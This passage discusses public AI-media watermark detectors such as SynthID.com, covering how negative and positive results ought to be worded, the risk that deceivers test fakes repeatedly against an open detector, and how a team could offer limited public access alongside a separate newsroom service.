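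Google opened SynthID.com to everyone on 7 October 2026. The site checks for invisible watermarks and, according to Novak, works only on images and videos made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Someone who wants to deceive people can avoid detection by using a different company's tool. A negative result should therefore read "no supported watermark found" rather than "not AI-generated", which many people would take as proof that a photograph is real.

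A positive result also needs careful wording. A photographer might remove dust from a genuine picture with an editing tool that adds a watermark, and that watermark would not mean the event in the picture was faked. The reviewer would still need to find out what the edit had changed.

Unlimited access to an online detector is risky because deceivers can test their fakes on it. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and the results are independent, someone who tries three versions of an image has about a 27% chance of getting at least one past it. With 20 versions, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real chance would often be lower, since versions of the same image may share the features that the detector recognises.

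The team could limit repeated tests of similar images and show the public a broad category instead of an exact score. Someone trying to fool the detector could get around the limit by opening more accounts, but that would take time. Newsrooms and fact-checkers could apply for exact scores and higher limits. The application should not require a university address, because freelancers and small local groups may need the tool most during an election.

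Fact-checking services and AI companies offer different kinds of access to their detectors. TrueMedia.org offered free checks of suspicious media from any source, which is useful to someone who does not know how an item was made. SynthID.com is also open to everyone but covers only certain companies' tools. Hive AI sells a detector that looks for traces from many generators, so a small newsroom may have to choose between paying for broad coverage and using free tools that each recognise only a few generators.

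Norden would like a common standard or tools that can read every company's labels. Either would save reviewers from uploading the same picture to several websites, but neither would catch pictures from generators that add no labels. Either would also let people who want to deceive check in one place whether they had removed every label.

The imagined team has published its detector and threshold, so it can no longer stop people from privately testing fakes against them. It could still run a separate service for newsrooms, with a newer version trained on recent fakes and a threshold it keeps secret. Each result would show the detector's error rates and how the share of alarms that are correct falls when fakes are rare. The team would also give users a contact for reporting wrong verdicts, and suspend the service if those reports showed it had become unreliable.
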